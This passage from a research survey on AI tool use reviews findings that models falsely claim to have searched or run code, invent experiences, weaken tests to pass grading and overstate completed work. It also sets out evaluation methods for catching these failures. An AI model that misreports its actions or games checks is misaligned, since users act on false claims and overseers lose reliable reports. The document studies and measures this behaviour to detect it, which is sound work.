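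OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) confirms that o3 sometimes made false claims about its actions, said it had completed tasks when it hadn't, and invented past experiences. To reduce this, OpenAI trained GPT-5 on tasks that were partly or wholly impossible and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't do them. In some of these tasks, OpenAI switched off tools or made them return error codes.

The company then gave the model questions that required browsing, but with a broken browser tool, and coding tasks that an obstacle made impossible. It also used a language model to look for deception in the chains of thought from real or representative conversations. The table shows the share of replies classed as deceptive, with figures from the GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 system cards. All the models except o3 are the "Thinking" versions.

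| Test | o3 | GPT-5 | GPT-5.1 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken browser tool | 61% | 11% | 9.4% | 9.1% |
| Impossible coding tasks | 47% | 17% | 17.6% | 25.6% |
| Ordinary conversations | 4.8% | 2.1% | 7.7% | 1.6% |

The fall from 61% to 11% suggests that the training helped, but o3 and GPT-5 differ in many other ways, so the comparison can't show how much it helped. Figures from different system cards are also only roughly comparable, since OpenAI may have changed the tests and monitors between them.

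GPT-5.1 did slightly better than GPT-5 when tested with a broken browser, but its rate of deception in ordinary conversations was more than three times GPT-5's. These results can differ because the broken-browser test measures only how a model behaves when a tool fails. The tool works during calculator hacking, so a model that does this can still pass the test.

The monitor also makes mistakes. On conversations that OpenAI had labelled, 81% of the replies it flagged were deceptive, and it caught 84% of the deceptive replies. If it performed equally well on ordinary conversations, the missed cases and false alarms would almost cancel out, and GPT-5's true rate would be 2.1% × 0.81 / 0.84, or about 2.0%. But a larger share of the flags will be false alarms where deception is rarer than in the labelled set.

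Models from developers other than OpenAI also misreport their tool use. *Are Your Agents Upward Deceivers?* (2025) tested 11 popular models on 200 tasks with obstacles such as broken tools or mismatched information sources. It found that agents concealed their failures and took unrequested actions without telling the user.

### Deception or trained habit

OpenAI counts a reply as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. By that definition, calculator hacking and invented code runs are both deception, whether or not the model meant to mislead anyone. In everyday use, the word also implies that the deceiver knows a statement is false, or at least doubts it, and wants someone else to believe it.

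Some of the behaviours in the study by Williams and colleagues are closer to this everyday meaning than others. They count a fact as fabricated only if the model presents it as true after indicating in its chain of thought that it isn't. But their definition of calculator hacking requires only that the model behaves as though it had searched, which it could do without considering what the user will believe. The system card's label, "to Avoid Citations", implies a purpose that this definition leaves out.

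Calculator hacking appeared in one model, became much rarer in the next and then increased again. This pattern fits well with a trained habit. A reward that changed between versions explains it more naturally than a general tendency to imitate how people write about their research, because that tendency should have produced calculator hacking in GPT-5 too. However, a reward can also teach a model to mislead deliberately.

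Invented experiences are harder to explain. A model gains nothing obvious by claiming to own a laptop, which suggests that it is continuing the kind of text a human expert might write. But such claims may have made answers more convincing to the graders that awarded points during training. OpenAI acknowledges that a model can pick up deception from the text it first learned from, or from earning high rewards when it tricks fallible graders. A model could learn to make false claims in either way without planning to deceive the user.

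A test can also label a reply deceptive when the model had conflicting instructions. When OpenAI removed the images from questions about charts, GPT-5.2 Thinking invented an answer 88.8% of the time if the prompt had strict output requirements, such as "Only output an integer", and 54% of the time if the requirements were lenient. A model that may write only a number can't explain that the chart is missing, but this accounts for only part of the problem, because the model still invented answers to more than half of the questions under the lenient requirements.

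"Deception" in the everyday sense fits best when a model's reasoning shows that it knows it hasn't searched and wants the user to think it has. It would also fit if the model misreported its tool use only when it expected nobody to check. The published rates of calculator hacking don't establish either condition. Trained habit explains those rates at least as well as deception does, and it suggests that developers should fix the reward.

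The distinction makes little difference to the user who asked about the museum. They may travel there on Saturday because they believe the model checked the opening hours.

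## Which tests catch tool misuse that simple checks pass?

Evaluators can catch misuse that simple checks pass by changing what a tool returns, tracing each argument to its source, comparing the model's account of what it did with the log, or running the same tasks on equivalent schemas. These tests take more work than parsing a call, and they still need a sound grader, because some graders give a model credit for tool calls it never made.

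### Credit for calls that never happened

Santillana compared two small Spanish-language models for computer-security work in *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026). On their developer's usual test of tool use, the smaller model (about 660 million parameters) scored 0.660 and the larger one (1.1 billion) scored 0.650. The smaller model wrote well-formed tool calls, but nobody had ever seen the larger one write any. The grader apparently gave credit whenever the right tool's name appeared in a response, so the larger model could earn points by mentioning the tool without calling it.

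Santillana then worked through a ladder of stricter tests:

1. Score the responses by keyword, as before.
2. Read the responses to six fixed prompts.
3. Give the model requests from its own training data, in the exact training format, and require a well-formed call. Then try new requests, with names and addresses that the training data didn't contain.
4. Measure the probability that the model gives to the token that opens a tool call.

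On the third test, the smaller model wrote a well-formed call for each of the six training requests, and the larger one wrote none. On the fourth, the larger model gave the opening token a probability between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000. Among the versions saved during its tool-use training, the one with the highest keyword score gave this token the lowest probability.

After retraining, the larger model wrote well-formed calls for 96% of 269 training requests. But 99% of these calls exactly matched the recorded ones, so the model could have memorized them. The new requests were more informative. Of the 166 that needed a call, the retrained model passed 54% and the smaller model 43%.

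Another 72 new requests needed no tool call. Before retraining, the larger model made no unnecessary calls on these, because it made only one call across all 238 requests. Santillana therefore also required the model to give a real answer. The table separates general security questions from near misses, which mention something like a shell command but ask only about a concept.

| Model | General: unneeded calls | General: passed | Near miss: unneeded calls | Near miss: passed |
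|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 65% | 35% | 91% | 9% |
| Larger model, before retraining | 0% | 56% | 0% | 57% |
| Larger model, after retraining | 33% | 60% | 78% | 17% |

Even with the extra requirement, the model that almost never calls a tool does best on the near misses, but it fails every request that needs a tool call. A score for restraint therefore means little without a score on those requests.

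Strict graders can make the opposite error and reject correct calls. An earlier version of Santillana's test left out the instructions that declared the tools. It also deleted special tokens from the output, so it would have counted a perfect call as missing. Santillana had to discard that version's score of zero out of eight.

A score can also depend on how much the grader repairs the output before checking it. *Beyond Fluent Generation* (Shahriar and Mastoi, 2026) tested five models with fewer than two billion parameters on 100 requests that each named the tool and listed every value. Each model answered every request twice, once by always taking the most likely token and once by sampling, for 1,000 outputs in total. A program then removed formatting marks and kept the text between the first and last braces. After this repair, 312 outputs parsed and 268 contained a correct call. Without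 it, 5 parsed. The best model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, wrote correct calls for 79% of the requests after repair, but only 5% of its raw outputs parsed.

The repaired score applies to applications that make the same repairs, and the strict score applies to those that don't. An average can also hide formatting faults that affect only one tool. When Qwen2.5-1.5B always took the most likely token, it succeeded on every calculation, email and to-do request but failed every weather request, because the program couldn't repair the format of its weather calls.

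Shahriar and Mastoi count extra arguments separately because their main measure of success ignores them. Only 2 of the 268 correct calls had any. Counting them could matter more elsewhere, because a grader that ignores extra arguments would pass an email call with a `cc` field that nobody asked for.

### Well-formed calls that exploit the test

A model can format almost all its tool calls correctly and still try to cheat. In *FrogNano*, Kim, Shi and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a coding agent with four billion parameters. They analysed 576,592 of its tool calls from training and set aside only 39 with malformed or unsupported names, about one in 14,800, but they still needed a separate audit for reward hacking.

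The audit covered 2,499 attempts at SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. Simple rules flagged 546 attempts with suspicious commands or edits. Three language models then judged the flagged attempts by majority vote. Most flags were false alarms, often because the agent had read a project's history during ordinary debugging.

The paper gives inconsistent rates of confirmed reward-hacking attempts. The main text gives 2.5% and a chart gives 3.07%, while an appendix lists 31 of the 546 flagged attempts as confirmed, which would be 1.2% of all attempts. In most confirmed cases, the agent weakened a test that would grade its work, which had no effect because the harness restores those tests before grading.

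Kim and colleagues report that no attempt succeeded through hacking, yet an appendix presents one case as "effective". They use that term for behaviour that could plausibly have changed the score, so the case doesn't prove that a hack earned credit. It is still hard to reconcile with their reported effective rate of zero.

The audit also classifies an unsupported claim that tests passed as a reporting problem, so the claim alone can't make an attempt count as a hack. The audit can therefore find a low rate of reward hacking even when the rate of false reports is higher.

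*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tests for exploits as well as correct answers. Its tasks include cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up programs. Each has an honest solution but also allows shortcuts, such as taking an answer from a file that isn't part of the task or inventing an intermediate result. A grader outside the agent's environment recomputes the answer to score correctness. Fixed rules then search the log of commands and file accesses for exploits, so a run can fail this check even if its answer is correct.

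The table shows four of the 13 models Thaman tested. All 13 date from 2024 and 2025, so the rates don't describe the latest models. The hard tasks take more work to complete honestly but offer the same opportunities to cheat.

| Model | Success | Exploits, standard tasks | Exploits, hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 88.5% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
| o3 | 87.9% | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 77.8% | 0.6% | 3.9% |
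| DeepSeek-R1-Zero | 81.2% | 13.9% | 22.3% |

Opus 4.5 and o3 have almost the same success rate, so a test that measured only correctness would not distinguish them. DeepSeek's R1-Zero and V3 share an architecture and their first stage of training, but R1-Zero was then trained with reinforcement learning and V3 mainly with supervised fine-tuning. Their later training also differed in other ways, so the comparison links reinforcement learning to exploits but doesn't prove that it caused them.

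Closing some of the openings, for example by restricting file access and protecting the grader, cut the average exploit rate from 6.5% to 0.8%, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Closing openings makes scores more trustworthy but a model's tendency to exploit harder to observe. Evaluators who want to measure that tendency need to leave some openings in place, in a safe environment.

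Thaman checked the rules by hand on 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs and found three false alarms and no missed exploits. But with a sample of only 50, almost 6% of unflagged runs could still contain exploits, which is higher than the measured exploit rate of eight of the 13 models. Reading the models' reasoning would miss more exploits, since 28% of those by models with visible reasoning came with no explicit rationale.

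### Altering a tool's result

The most direct test of whether an answer depends on a tool is to change what the tool returns and keep everything else the same. *Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) describes such a test for a search agent, in which the prompt, tools, limits and method of choosing tokens are fixed and only the returned evidence differs.

Suppose an evaluator wants to know whether an agent uses its search results when it answers 200 questions about museum opening hours. The test has four steps:

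1. Ask each question several times without the search tool. If the model gives the right answer every time, count the answer as known.
2. Run the agent with the tool and save each result.
3. Restart each run from the point where the tool returns, with the same result, and count how many answers change by chance.
4. Restart it again with a plausible altered result, such as 11:00 instead of 10:00, and count how many answers change.

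The counts below are invented.

| | Known answers (120) | Other answers (80) | All (200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer changes with the same result | 6 (5%) | 8 (10%) | 14 (7%) |
| Answer changes with an altered result | 18 (15%) | 64 (80%) | 82 (41%) |
| Difference | 10 points | 70 points | 34 points |

The agent mostly uses the tool's results when it needs them, since the difference is 70 points on questions where the model didn't already know the answer. The overall difference of 34 points understates this because it includes questions the model could answer without the tool.

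Another agent could get the same overall difference of 34 points while behaving much worse. Suppose it could answer only 20 of the 200 questions without looking them up, and also showed a difference of 10 points on those. Its difference on the other 180 questions would then be only about 37 points.

Controlling for questions the model can answer without its tools would also help to interpret the image experiments. Hou and colleagues conclude that their model CodeV relies on its tools, although altered crops rarely changed its final answer. CodeV may often make no use of its crops, or it may have been able to answer most of the questions from the full image.

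Small differences on known answers need careful interpretation, because a model that remembers a museum's correct opening hours may have good reason to reject a false result. Using invented museums avoids this problem, because the model can't already know their hours.

The alteration also has to be believable, since a model that doesn't normally base its answers on tool results can still notice nonsense. The evaluator should count changes in the final answer, not in a verdict on the evidence such as the one Proof-of-Use rewards.

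*TACO* (2026), a method for training models to use tools, includes a related measure. It makes the model answer just before a tool call and again afterwards, scores both answers from −1 to 1, and subtracts:

Δ = score after the call − score before the call

An answer the model had already settled on before the call cancels out of Δ. But Δ is zero both when the model ignores the result and when it reads a result that confirms an already correct answer. Any reasoning after the call also affects the second score. Δ therefore measures whether the call helped, while the altered-result test measures whether the answer depended on the result.

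### Tracing each argument to its source

An altered result can't reveal that the call itself was wrong. For that, an evaluator can ask where each part of the call came from. She, Liang and Kang (2026), in *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis*, built a program called ProvenanceGuard that does this before a call runs. It uses a language model to ask three questions:

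1. Does the tool suit the step that the agent is trying to carry out? If a user wants to request $30 from Daniel, a tool that sends money fails.
2. Does each argument follow from the request or from an earlier result? An amount of $300 fails. A rent payment of $1,700 passes if the user owes two months at $850, even though the total appears nowhere in the text.
3. Does the request support only one action? If the user says to "handle" a payment request, the agent could pay it, decline it or ask what to do, so a payment fails.

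The language model doesn't see the proposed call when it answers the third question, which keeps it from simply defending the agent's choice.

The researchers compared this with asking a language model directly whether a call matched the user's intent. They tested 11 models as checkers on recorded runs from two benchmarks. The table shows the averages.

| Measure | Direct judgement | ProvenanceGuard |
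|---|---|---|
| Bad runs missed, Agent-SafetyBench (148 runs) | 44.3% | 2.1% |
| Bad runs missed, WorkBench (62 runs) | 32.4% | 18.7% |
| Good runs stopped, Agent-SafetyBench (34 runs) | 10.9% | 14.5% |
| Successful runs stopped, WorkBench (326 runs) | 31.2% | 13.0% |

The Agent-SafetyBench runs come from requests with missing information, which the third question is designed to catch. WorkBench has a broader mix of errors, and ProvenanceGuard still missed almost a fifth of them. On Agent-SafetyBench, the increase in the number of good runs that were stopped is not statistically significant, but 34 runs are too few to rule out a real increase.

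ProvenanceGuard checks only tools that change something, such as those that send money or edit files. It would therefore miss calculator hacking, where the model uses a read-only browser. It also exempts free text, such as the body of an email, because the model is supposed to write that itself. It does not check the agent's plan, so a call can pass because it fits a plan the user never wanted.

Checking only the arguments would miss some errors where a request's values happen to fit an irrelevant tool. In the PlayStation example, the game's title and region both come from the user's request, but the tool checks Nintendo sales. Only the question about the tool itself could reveal the mistake.

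An agent can also base a tool-call value on an irrelevant stored memory. For example, it might choose "quick" validation because a memory says the user skims novels. A checker that looks only at the request and earlier results should reject that value. If a developer also lets the checker accept memories as evidence, the checker has to test whether each memory is relevant to the task.

### Comparing the account with the log

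None of these tests checks what the model later tells the user, and most tool benchmarks don't either. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) points out that most tool benchmarks score an invented result the same as an honest report of failure whenever both lead to a wrong answer.

To check a model's account of its actions, an evaluator looks for each claimed action in the log. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) describes a way to do this in bulk by translating an agent's plan, log and final report into the same six types of action and comparing them. Using so few types makes thousands of sessions comparable, but a search for opening hours and a search for 17 + 25 would probably count as the same action.

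A simple rule can find the clearest cases of fabricated tool use. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) uses a program that marks a run as fabricated if the log contains no tool output but the final answer reports a tool's action or result. The rule excludes refusals and statements of intent. The researchers compared it with two language-model judges on 734 wrong answers without a tool call, but they treat the comparison as provisional until people have labelled the cases. The rule would miss calculator hacking, because the log contains a tool's output.

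A false claim can affect what an agent does next as well as what it tells the user. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that clicked a payment button and claimed to see a message confirming the payment, though the tool's output contained no such message. The agent then created real calendar events from booking details it had never seen.

A report that describes a real action but overstates what it showed is harder to judge. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) gives the example of an agent that tested a plugin with a simulated client. The test finished in 19 milliseconds, and the agent assured the user that the plugin would start normally, but the plugin hung on the user's next attempt. The log confirms that the test ran, but the evaluator also has to check whether the test supports the agent's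 claim. Automatic checks of such claims missed some false ones and flagged some true ones, so the researchers recommend them as an aid to human review.

The log can also be wrong, because a tool's code usually turns its internal result into text for the model, and that text can leave out something important. Suppose a search tool scans only the first 100 files in a project and returns "no matches found". An agent that reports no matches in the project agrees with the log but may still be wrong. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (2026) proposes an audit that compares the text from each tool with what its code did, including whether it cut a list short or estimated a value.

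Developers now run some of these checks themselves. According to *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), Anthropic scores "false completion claims" in its Claude 5 system cards, and OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours of GPT-5.6 in coding. OpenAI can also use deployment simulation to look for false reports before release. Anthropic acknowledges that Opus 5 can pass on unverified claims from subagents (agents it has given part of a task). A useful log therefore must also include the subagents' calls.

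### A few tasks on each schema

A test on one schema can't show whether a model will misuse the same tools when a developer presents them differently. PIPE tests this for renamed actions, but a developer may be choosing among dozens of equivalent schemas, too many to test each one fully.

In their study of schema bias, Liu and colleagues looked for a way to rank schemas by difficulty using less compute. They compared several such estimates with their full results for nine models, using rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings are identical and around 0 when they are unrelated.

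| Evidence about each schema | Rank correlation with the full test |
|---|---|
| Probability the model gives to the correct calls for simple instructions | 0.52 |
| How often it follows the schema's rules on simple instructions | 0.57 |
| Success on 36 real tasks | 0.72 |
| Success on about 100 real tasks | 0.81 |
| Success on 800 real tasks | 0.92 |

The first two estimates used a few dozen instructions generated automatically from the schema. The 36 real tasks gave a better estimate with about as many examples, so the improvement came from the content of the tasks. On the four existing benchmarks, 36 tasks also ranked the schemas nearly as well as the full set.

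A developer can test for tool misuse by first checking that several schemas allow the same results, then running the same random sample of tasks on each. The grader has to compare the final actions and values, because many failures produce no error message.

A small sample can rank schemas without measuring each one precisely. If a model succeeds on half of 100 tasks, the margin of error is about 10 percentage points either way, and with 36 tasks it is about 16. Either sample is large enough to detect Qwen3-4B's 41-point loss from merged tools, but not a three-point loss.

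### Choosing a test

The table lists what each test can detect and what an evaluator needs to run it. Outside researchers can run some of the tests on a commercial model if they supply the tools themselves, but checking a deployed product's account of its actions requires its full log.

| Test | What it detects | What it misses | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict parsing and schema check | Malformed calls, missing or extra arguments | Valid calls that are wrong or useless | Raw output and schema |
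| Requests that need no call, with an answer required | Unnecessary calls and empty replies | A model that rarely calls tools, unless other requests need a call | Model's replies and calls |
| Exploit audit | Known kinds of shortcut | New kinds of shortcut, false reports | Full log of commands and file changes |
| Altered result | Answers that don't depend on the tool | Wrong calls, and reliance on results that confirm known answers | Control over what the tool returns, repeated runs |
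| Argument tracing | Unsuitable tools, values without a source, unjustified guesses | Errors in free text, mistaken plans, ignored results | Request, schemas, earlier results and proposed call |
| Account against log | Invented calls, misreported results | Errors in the tool's own output, useless calls reported honestly | Final reply and full log, including subagents |
| Sample of tasks on equivalent schemas | Large differences in success between schemas | Small differences, misuse that is equally common on every schema | Ability to rewrite the schemas and run the tasks |

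## Which training methods make models less dependent on the interface?

Training on varied interfaces can make a model far better at handling the kinds of change it was trained on, but the gains on new kinds of change are smaller and sometimes disappear. Developers can hide the tools' names during training, vary the whole interface, or penalise a model for choosing differently when only the presentation changes. They can also leave the model as it is and change its input.

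### Hiding the names

Function masking is an early method. Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Hammer*, used it to train small models for phones and similar devices. They were concerned that models choose tools by familiar names instead of descriptions. For each masked example, the training program makes three changes:

- It replaces every tool and parameter name with a random string.
- It randomises the default values and adds them to the parameter descriptions.
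- It rewrites the target call to match.

The Oslo call might become `xq7(p3="Oslo", k9="2026-12-12")`. The model can't rely on a memorised name here, so it has to use the description to find the right string.

Lin and colleagues trained models on 60,000 calls from an existing dataset and 7,500 examples in which the right tool was missing and the correct response was to call nothing. They added the 7,500 examples because training on calls alone had made models worse at recognising when no tool fits.

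The paper's best comparison is with xLAM-7B-fc, which also started from a DeepSeek-Coder model and trained on the same 60,000 calls, but without masking. Across five test sets, the masked model averaged an F1 of 74.9 for tool names and arguments together, against 67.7 for xLAM. It scored 26 points higher than xLAM on one set and 16 higher on another, but 4 to 6 points lower on two others. Some of the difference could come from the masked model's 7,500 extra training examples.

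In a smaller experiment to isolate the effect of masking, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-1.5B on one benchmark's training data and varied the share of masked examples. More masking slowed learning on that benchmark but improved results on a different one, as one would expect if names were a shortcut that helps only with familiar tools.

Tajdini and colleagues object that hiding tool names leaves other cues, such as a tool's position in the list and the set of tools available. One of their training runs shows how much position can matter. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on lists that gave tools neutral names such as `function_01` and included one added near-duplicate tool. They then tested whether the model would choose the cheaper or faster of two equivalent tools when asked to. It succeeded in 70.8% of cases when the right tool came first and in 16.5% when the other one did.

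### Training on disturbed tools

Zhou and colleagues use domain randomization, an idea from robotics. A robot trained in a simulator with varied friction, lighting and sensor noise is more likely to cope with the real world. Their method, ToolRL-DR, uses the same code and reward as ToolRL, the reinforcement-learning method of Qian and colleagues, and changes only the data.

They replaced about 4,000 ordinary examples with ones altered in 16 of the 22 ways used in AgentRobustBench. They left out runtime errors such as timeouts because the training data were fixed and these errors occur only when a tool runs. A second version kept half the ordinary examples. The table shows the accuracy of four versions of Qwen2.5-3B on the benchmark.

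| Training | No disturbance | Misleading information | Error on first call |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 60.8% | 16.2% | 37.1% |
| ToolRL | 63.8% | 18.8% | 32.3% |
| ToolRL-DR, half disturbed | 65.8% | 29.5% | 42.6% |
| ToolRL-DR, all disturbed | 64.3% | 31.2% | 41.2% |

Zhou and colleagues report that ToolRL-DR loses 23.1 points of accuracy when a runtime error occurs, compared with 31.5 for ToolRL. That is a reduction of about 27%, though ToolRL-DR was never trained on runtime errors. The original model, before either kind of training, lost 23.7 points, so the disturbed data mostly prevented the additional loss that ToolRL training caused. ToolRL-DR was about four points more accurate than the original model both with and without errors.

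The failures suggest that ToolRL-DR is more persistent than ToolRL. ToolRL made no further call after an error in 380 failed attempts, compared with 240 for ToolRL-DR. Wrong calls rose from 428 with ToolRL to 462 with ToolRL-DR, so some of the extra calls were mistaken. Recovering from a single error is also an easy test of persistence. ToolRL recovered from a single timeout in 47.7% of cases, but in only 14.6% when the timeout could occur up to three times. Zhou and colleagues did not run this harder test on ToolRL-DR.

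Another of their experiments is better evidence of transfer. They trained on all the disturbances except misleading information about tools, and accuracy on misleading information still rose from 18.8% to 23.0%. It reached 30.3% with a training set of the same size that included such examples, so a little over a third of that gain came without any practice on that kind of disturbance.

### One schema or seven

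The K2 Team trained its models on nine combinations of notation but did not train a model on a single combination for comparison. Liu and colleagues made that kind of comparison for tool structure by training copies of Qwen3-4B on either the original schema or a mixture of seven schemas. Both conditions used the same 2,000 requests, drawn from eight of their twelve areas of daily life.

For supervised fine-tuning, a program produced the correct calls in each schema. The reinforcement learning runs used GRPO, with a reward for completing the task exactly, partial credit for correct actions, and penalties for extra actions and for breaking the protocol. The table shows the change in success rate, in percentage points, averaged over three runs.

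| Schema at test | Before training | Supervised, one schema | Supervised, seven | Reinforcement, one schema | Reinforcement, seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 77% | +2 | −8 | +5 | +4 |
| All tools in an area merged | 36% | +11 | +34 | +11 | +43 |
| Transaction | 28% | −10 | +23 | +2 | +34 |
| Schema discovery | 7% | −5 | +67 | +6 | +68 |
| Reference resolution | 77% | −13 | −4 | +6 | +11 |
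| All areas shown, one merged tool each (not in the mixture) | 66% | −26 | 0 | +5 | +5 |
| No descriptions (not in the mixture) | 78% | 0 | −10 | +4 | +3 |

After training on the original schema alone, the model still performed poorly on the hard schemas, whichever training method the researchers used. The large gains therefore came from practice with varied schemas rather than from more practice with tools. Reinforcement learning on seven schemas produced these gains without lowering any score, whereas supervised fine-tuning lowered scores on several schemas the model already handled well.

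These losses vary greatly between runs. After supervised training on seven schemas, success with the original schema ranged from 42% to 84% across four runs. After training on an earlier mixture, Qwen2.5-7B, which had more room to improve, did better on every schema tested.

The wording of the training examples also matters. A model fine-tuned on 500 requests written from templates averaged 45% across ten schemas in unfamiliar areas, compared with 68% when the same requests were worded casually. With 4,000 template examples, it reached only 61%. The main comparison used template requests, so it may understate what supervised fine-tuning can do, although reinforcement learning used the same requests without these losses.

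### Three conditions for a repair

Liu and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning repairs a hard schema under three conditions:

- The training data must include that schema.
- The training must not include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from its original behaviour.
- The environment must reject invalid calls.

Even a small KL penalty greatly reduced schema discovery. In an earlier mixture of six schemas, success reached 75% without the penalty and 25% with it. When the researchers fine-tuned the model on recordings first, reinforcement learning reached 75% despite the penalty, probably because fine-tuning had already changed the model a lot.

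The evidence for the other two conditions is weaker. In one run, training only on transactions with a small KL penalty raised success with schema discovery, which was absent from the training data, from 7% to 49%. Without the penalty, transaction training raised it to only 20%. Supervised training on transactions alone also raised success with merged tools from 37% to 75%. These results come from one or two runs each, but they contradict the paper's claim that training repairs a schema "only when that variant appears in the training data".

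Rejecting invalid calls improved schema discovery but made little difference on transactions, the schema used in training. When the environment executed invalid calls instead, the transaction-trained model scored only 8% on schema discovery, compared with 49% with rejections, while its transaction score of 76% was about the same. Explaining the error made no difference, as bare refusals also led to 49% on schema discovery.

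### New tools and new kinds of change

Much of the gain from training on seven schemas carried over to the four areas the model had not trained on. Reinforcement learning kept 65% of its gain on transactions and 71% on schema discovery, while supervised fine-tuning kept 43% and 67%.

To test new changes to the schema, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned another copy of the model on a different set of seven changes. They didn't repeat this test with reinforcement learning.

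| What the test used | Change in success |
|---|---|
| Changes from training | +14.6 points |
| A stronger version of a trained change | +11.2 |
| New combinations of trained changes | +8.8 |
| One merged tool per area, or schema discovery | +1.2 |
| New ways of splitting and merging tools | −2.4 |

A stronger version might divide a tool by four cut-off values instead of one. The model could apply what it had learned to such variations, but that learning gave it almost no benefit when it had to build its calls in an unfamiliar way.

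Even on the kinds of interface change used in training, the gains carried over poorly to other benchmarks. The researchers tested one reinforcement-trained model on τ²-bench, BFCL, AutomationBench and MCP-Atlas with rewritten tools. Its scores rose by an average of 3 points on the changes it had practised and 0.3 points on the others. One practised change was merging all the tools, and training had raised the score on that change by 43 points on the invented tasks. The score rose by 21 points in τ²-bench's shop and 12 on AutomationBench, but by only 1 on BFCL, where it had been zero. The lack of second attempts on these benchmarks may explain part of the difference.

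### Penalising inconsistent choices

When a model trains on several interfaces in the usual way, each attempt earns its own reward, and the training never compares the model's choices across interfaces. Tajdini and colleagues add such a comparison in their method, Cross-Interface Policy Regularization (CIPR). It works as follows:

1. **Neutral names.** The program replaces all tool and parameter names with neutral identifiers.
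2. **Degraded twins.** It makes a second version of the tool list in which every tool has a worse copy. A forecast tool, for example, gains a twin whose description marks it as deprecated. The program then shuffles the list and assigns new identifiers, so `function_01` might become `function_42` and its twin `function_73`.
3. **Comparison.** The program knows which tools correspond, so it can compare the probabilities the model gives to them, and to making no call, under the two interfaces.
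4. **Penalty.** Training adds a penalty for differences to the usual reward for correct calls.

The penalty uses the KL divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another:

D(P‖Q) = Σ_a P(a) × ln[ P(a) / Q(a) ]

Here P(a) and Q(a) are the probabilities of action a under the two interfaces. Suppose a user asks about the weather, and the model can call a forecast tool, call a hotel tool or make no call.

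| Action | First interface, P | Second interface, Q |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast tool | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Hotel tool | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| No call | 0.10 | 0.10 |

The divergence is 0.8 × ln(1.6) + 0.1 × ln(0.25) + 0.1 × ln(1), or about 0.24. If training changes Q to 0.75, 0.15 and 0.10, the divergence falls to about 0.01. Consistency alone doesn't make a model correct, because the divergence would be zero if the model chose the hotel tool with the same probability under both interfaces.

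CIPR has two KL terms. The rescoring term takes a response the model wrote under the first interface, changes only the identifiers, and compares the model's probabilities at the same points in the text. The rollout term averages the probabilities within each of two groups of responses, then compares the averages. The model writes one group under each interface, and the second group includes the twins. Generating an extra group for every prompt increases the compute needed for training.

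### What the consistency penalty adds

Tajdini and colleagues tested CIPR on 2,501 BFCL items with 13 kinds of change that were absent from training, adapted from those devised by Zhou and colleagues. In the hardest kinds, the model has to choose a cheaper or faster equivalent of the right tool that has a new name, over the costlier or slower one that keeps the old name. The table shows average accuracy across all the changes beside accuracy on the original items.

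| Training | Names at test | Qwen2.5-3B, original items | Qwen2.5-3B, changed | Qwen3.5-4B, original items | Qwen3.5-4B, changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolRL | Original | 73.3% | 40.6% | 84.8% | 76.4% |
| ToolRL | Neutral | 70.7% | 49.5% | 84.6% | 73.4% |
| Several interfaces, no KL terms | Neutral | 74.0% | 54.2% | 84.8% | 79.7% |
| CIPR | Neutral | 74.9% | 56.1% | 85.0% | 80.7% |

On the changed items, CIPR scores 15.5 points higher than ordinary ToolRL with Qwen2.5-3B and 4.3 points higher with Qwen3.5-4B. Of the 15.5 points, 8.9 come from using neutral names at test time, 4.7 from training on several interfaces, and 1.9 from the consistency penalty. For Qwen3.5-4B, the penalty adds 1.0 point. The researchers trained each configuration only once, so differences this small could be chance variation between training runs.

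The paper's abstract says that interface changes reduce accuracy by "nearly 25%" and that CIPR recovers 10.5%. Both figures appear to be percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B on a single group of changes, in which the request doesn't say whether the user prefers a cheap or fast tool. On this group, ToolRL fell from 84.8% to 60.2%, a loss of 24.6 points, or 29% of its original score. The 10.5-point gain matches that of the model trained on several interfaces without the penalty, which reached 70.7%. CIPR reached 73.0%, a gain of 12.8 points. This group is also a debatable test of correctness, because calling the more expensive of two equivalent tools still does what the user asked.

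Removing the twins from CIPR lowers scores more than removing the penalty. On requests for a cheap or fast tool, Qwen2.5-3B scored 53.6% with full CIPR, 51.7% without the penalty and 48.1% without the twins. Replacing the twins and shuffling with one added tool lowered the score to 43.7%, below the 46.0% from ordinary ToolRL with neutral names. Badly chosen variation can therefore be worse than none, here because it taught the model to rely on position.

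Other benchmarks are less favourable to CIPR. On RoTBench's altered levels, with neutral names, Qwen3.5-4B scored 39.7% after CIPR and 49.0% after training on several interfaces without the penalty. On τ²-bench, its scores with CIPR changed little when the interface changed, but ordinary ToolRL scored higher before and after every group of changes. In the shop, for example, ToolRL scored 66.7 with the original tools and CIPR scored 57.3. The margins of error are wide, but a small drop after an interface change is of little use to a developer if the model scored lower to begin with.

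CIPR also doesn't reduce errors in arguments, since the penalty compares only the choice of tool. When Qwen3.5-4B chose the right tool, it got the arguments wrong in about 12% of cases, with or without CIPR. After CIPR, it called no tool slightly more often. Tajdini and colleagues point out that a model can lower the penalty partly by giving more probability to making no call under both interfaces.

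### Renaming tools to suit the model

PA-Tool works in the opposite direction to function masking. Instead of teaching a model to ignore names, Lee and colleagues give it names that it already expects:

1. They show the model a tool's description and have it propose a name 32 times, with some randomness.
2. For each proposal, they count how many of the others are nearly the same. If the longest proposal has 20 characters, two names count as nearly the same when at most four single-character edits separate them.
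3. They keep the proposal with the highest count and map it to the tool's real name. They do the same for parameters.

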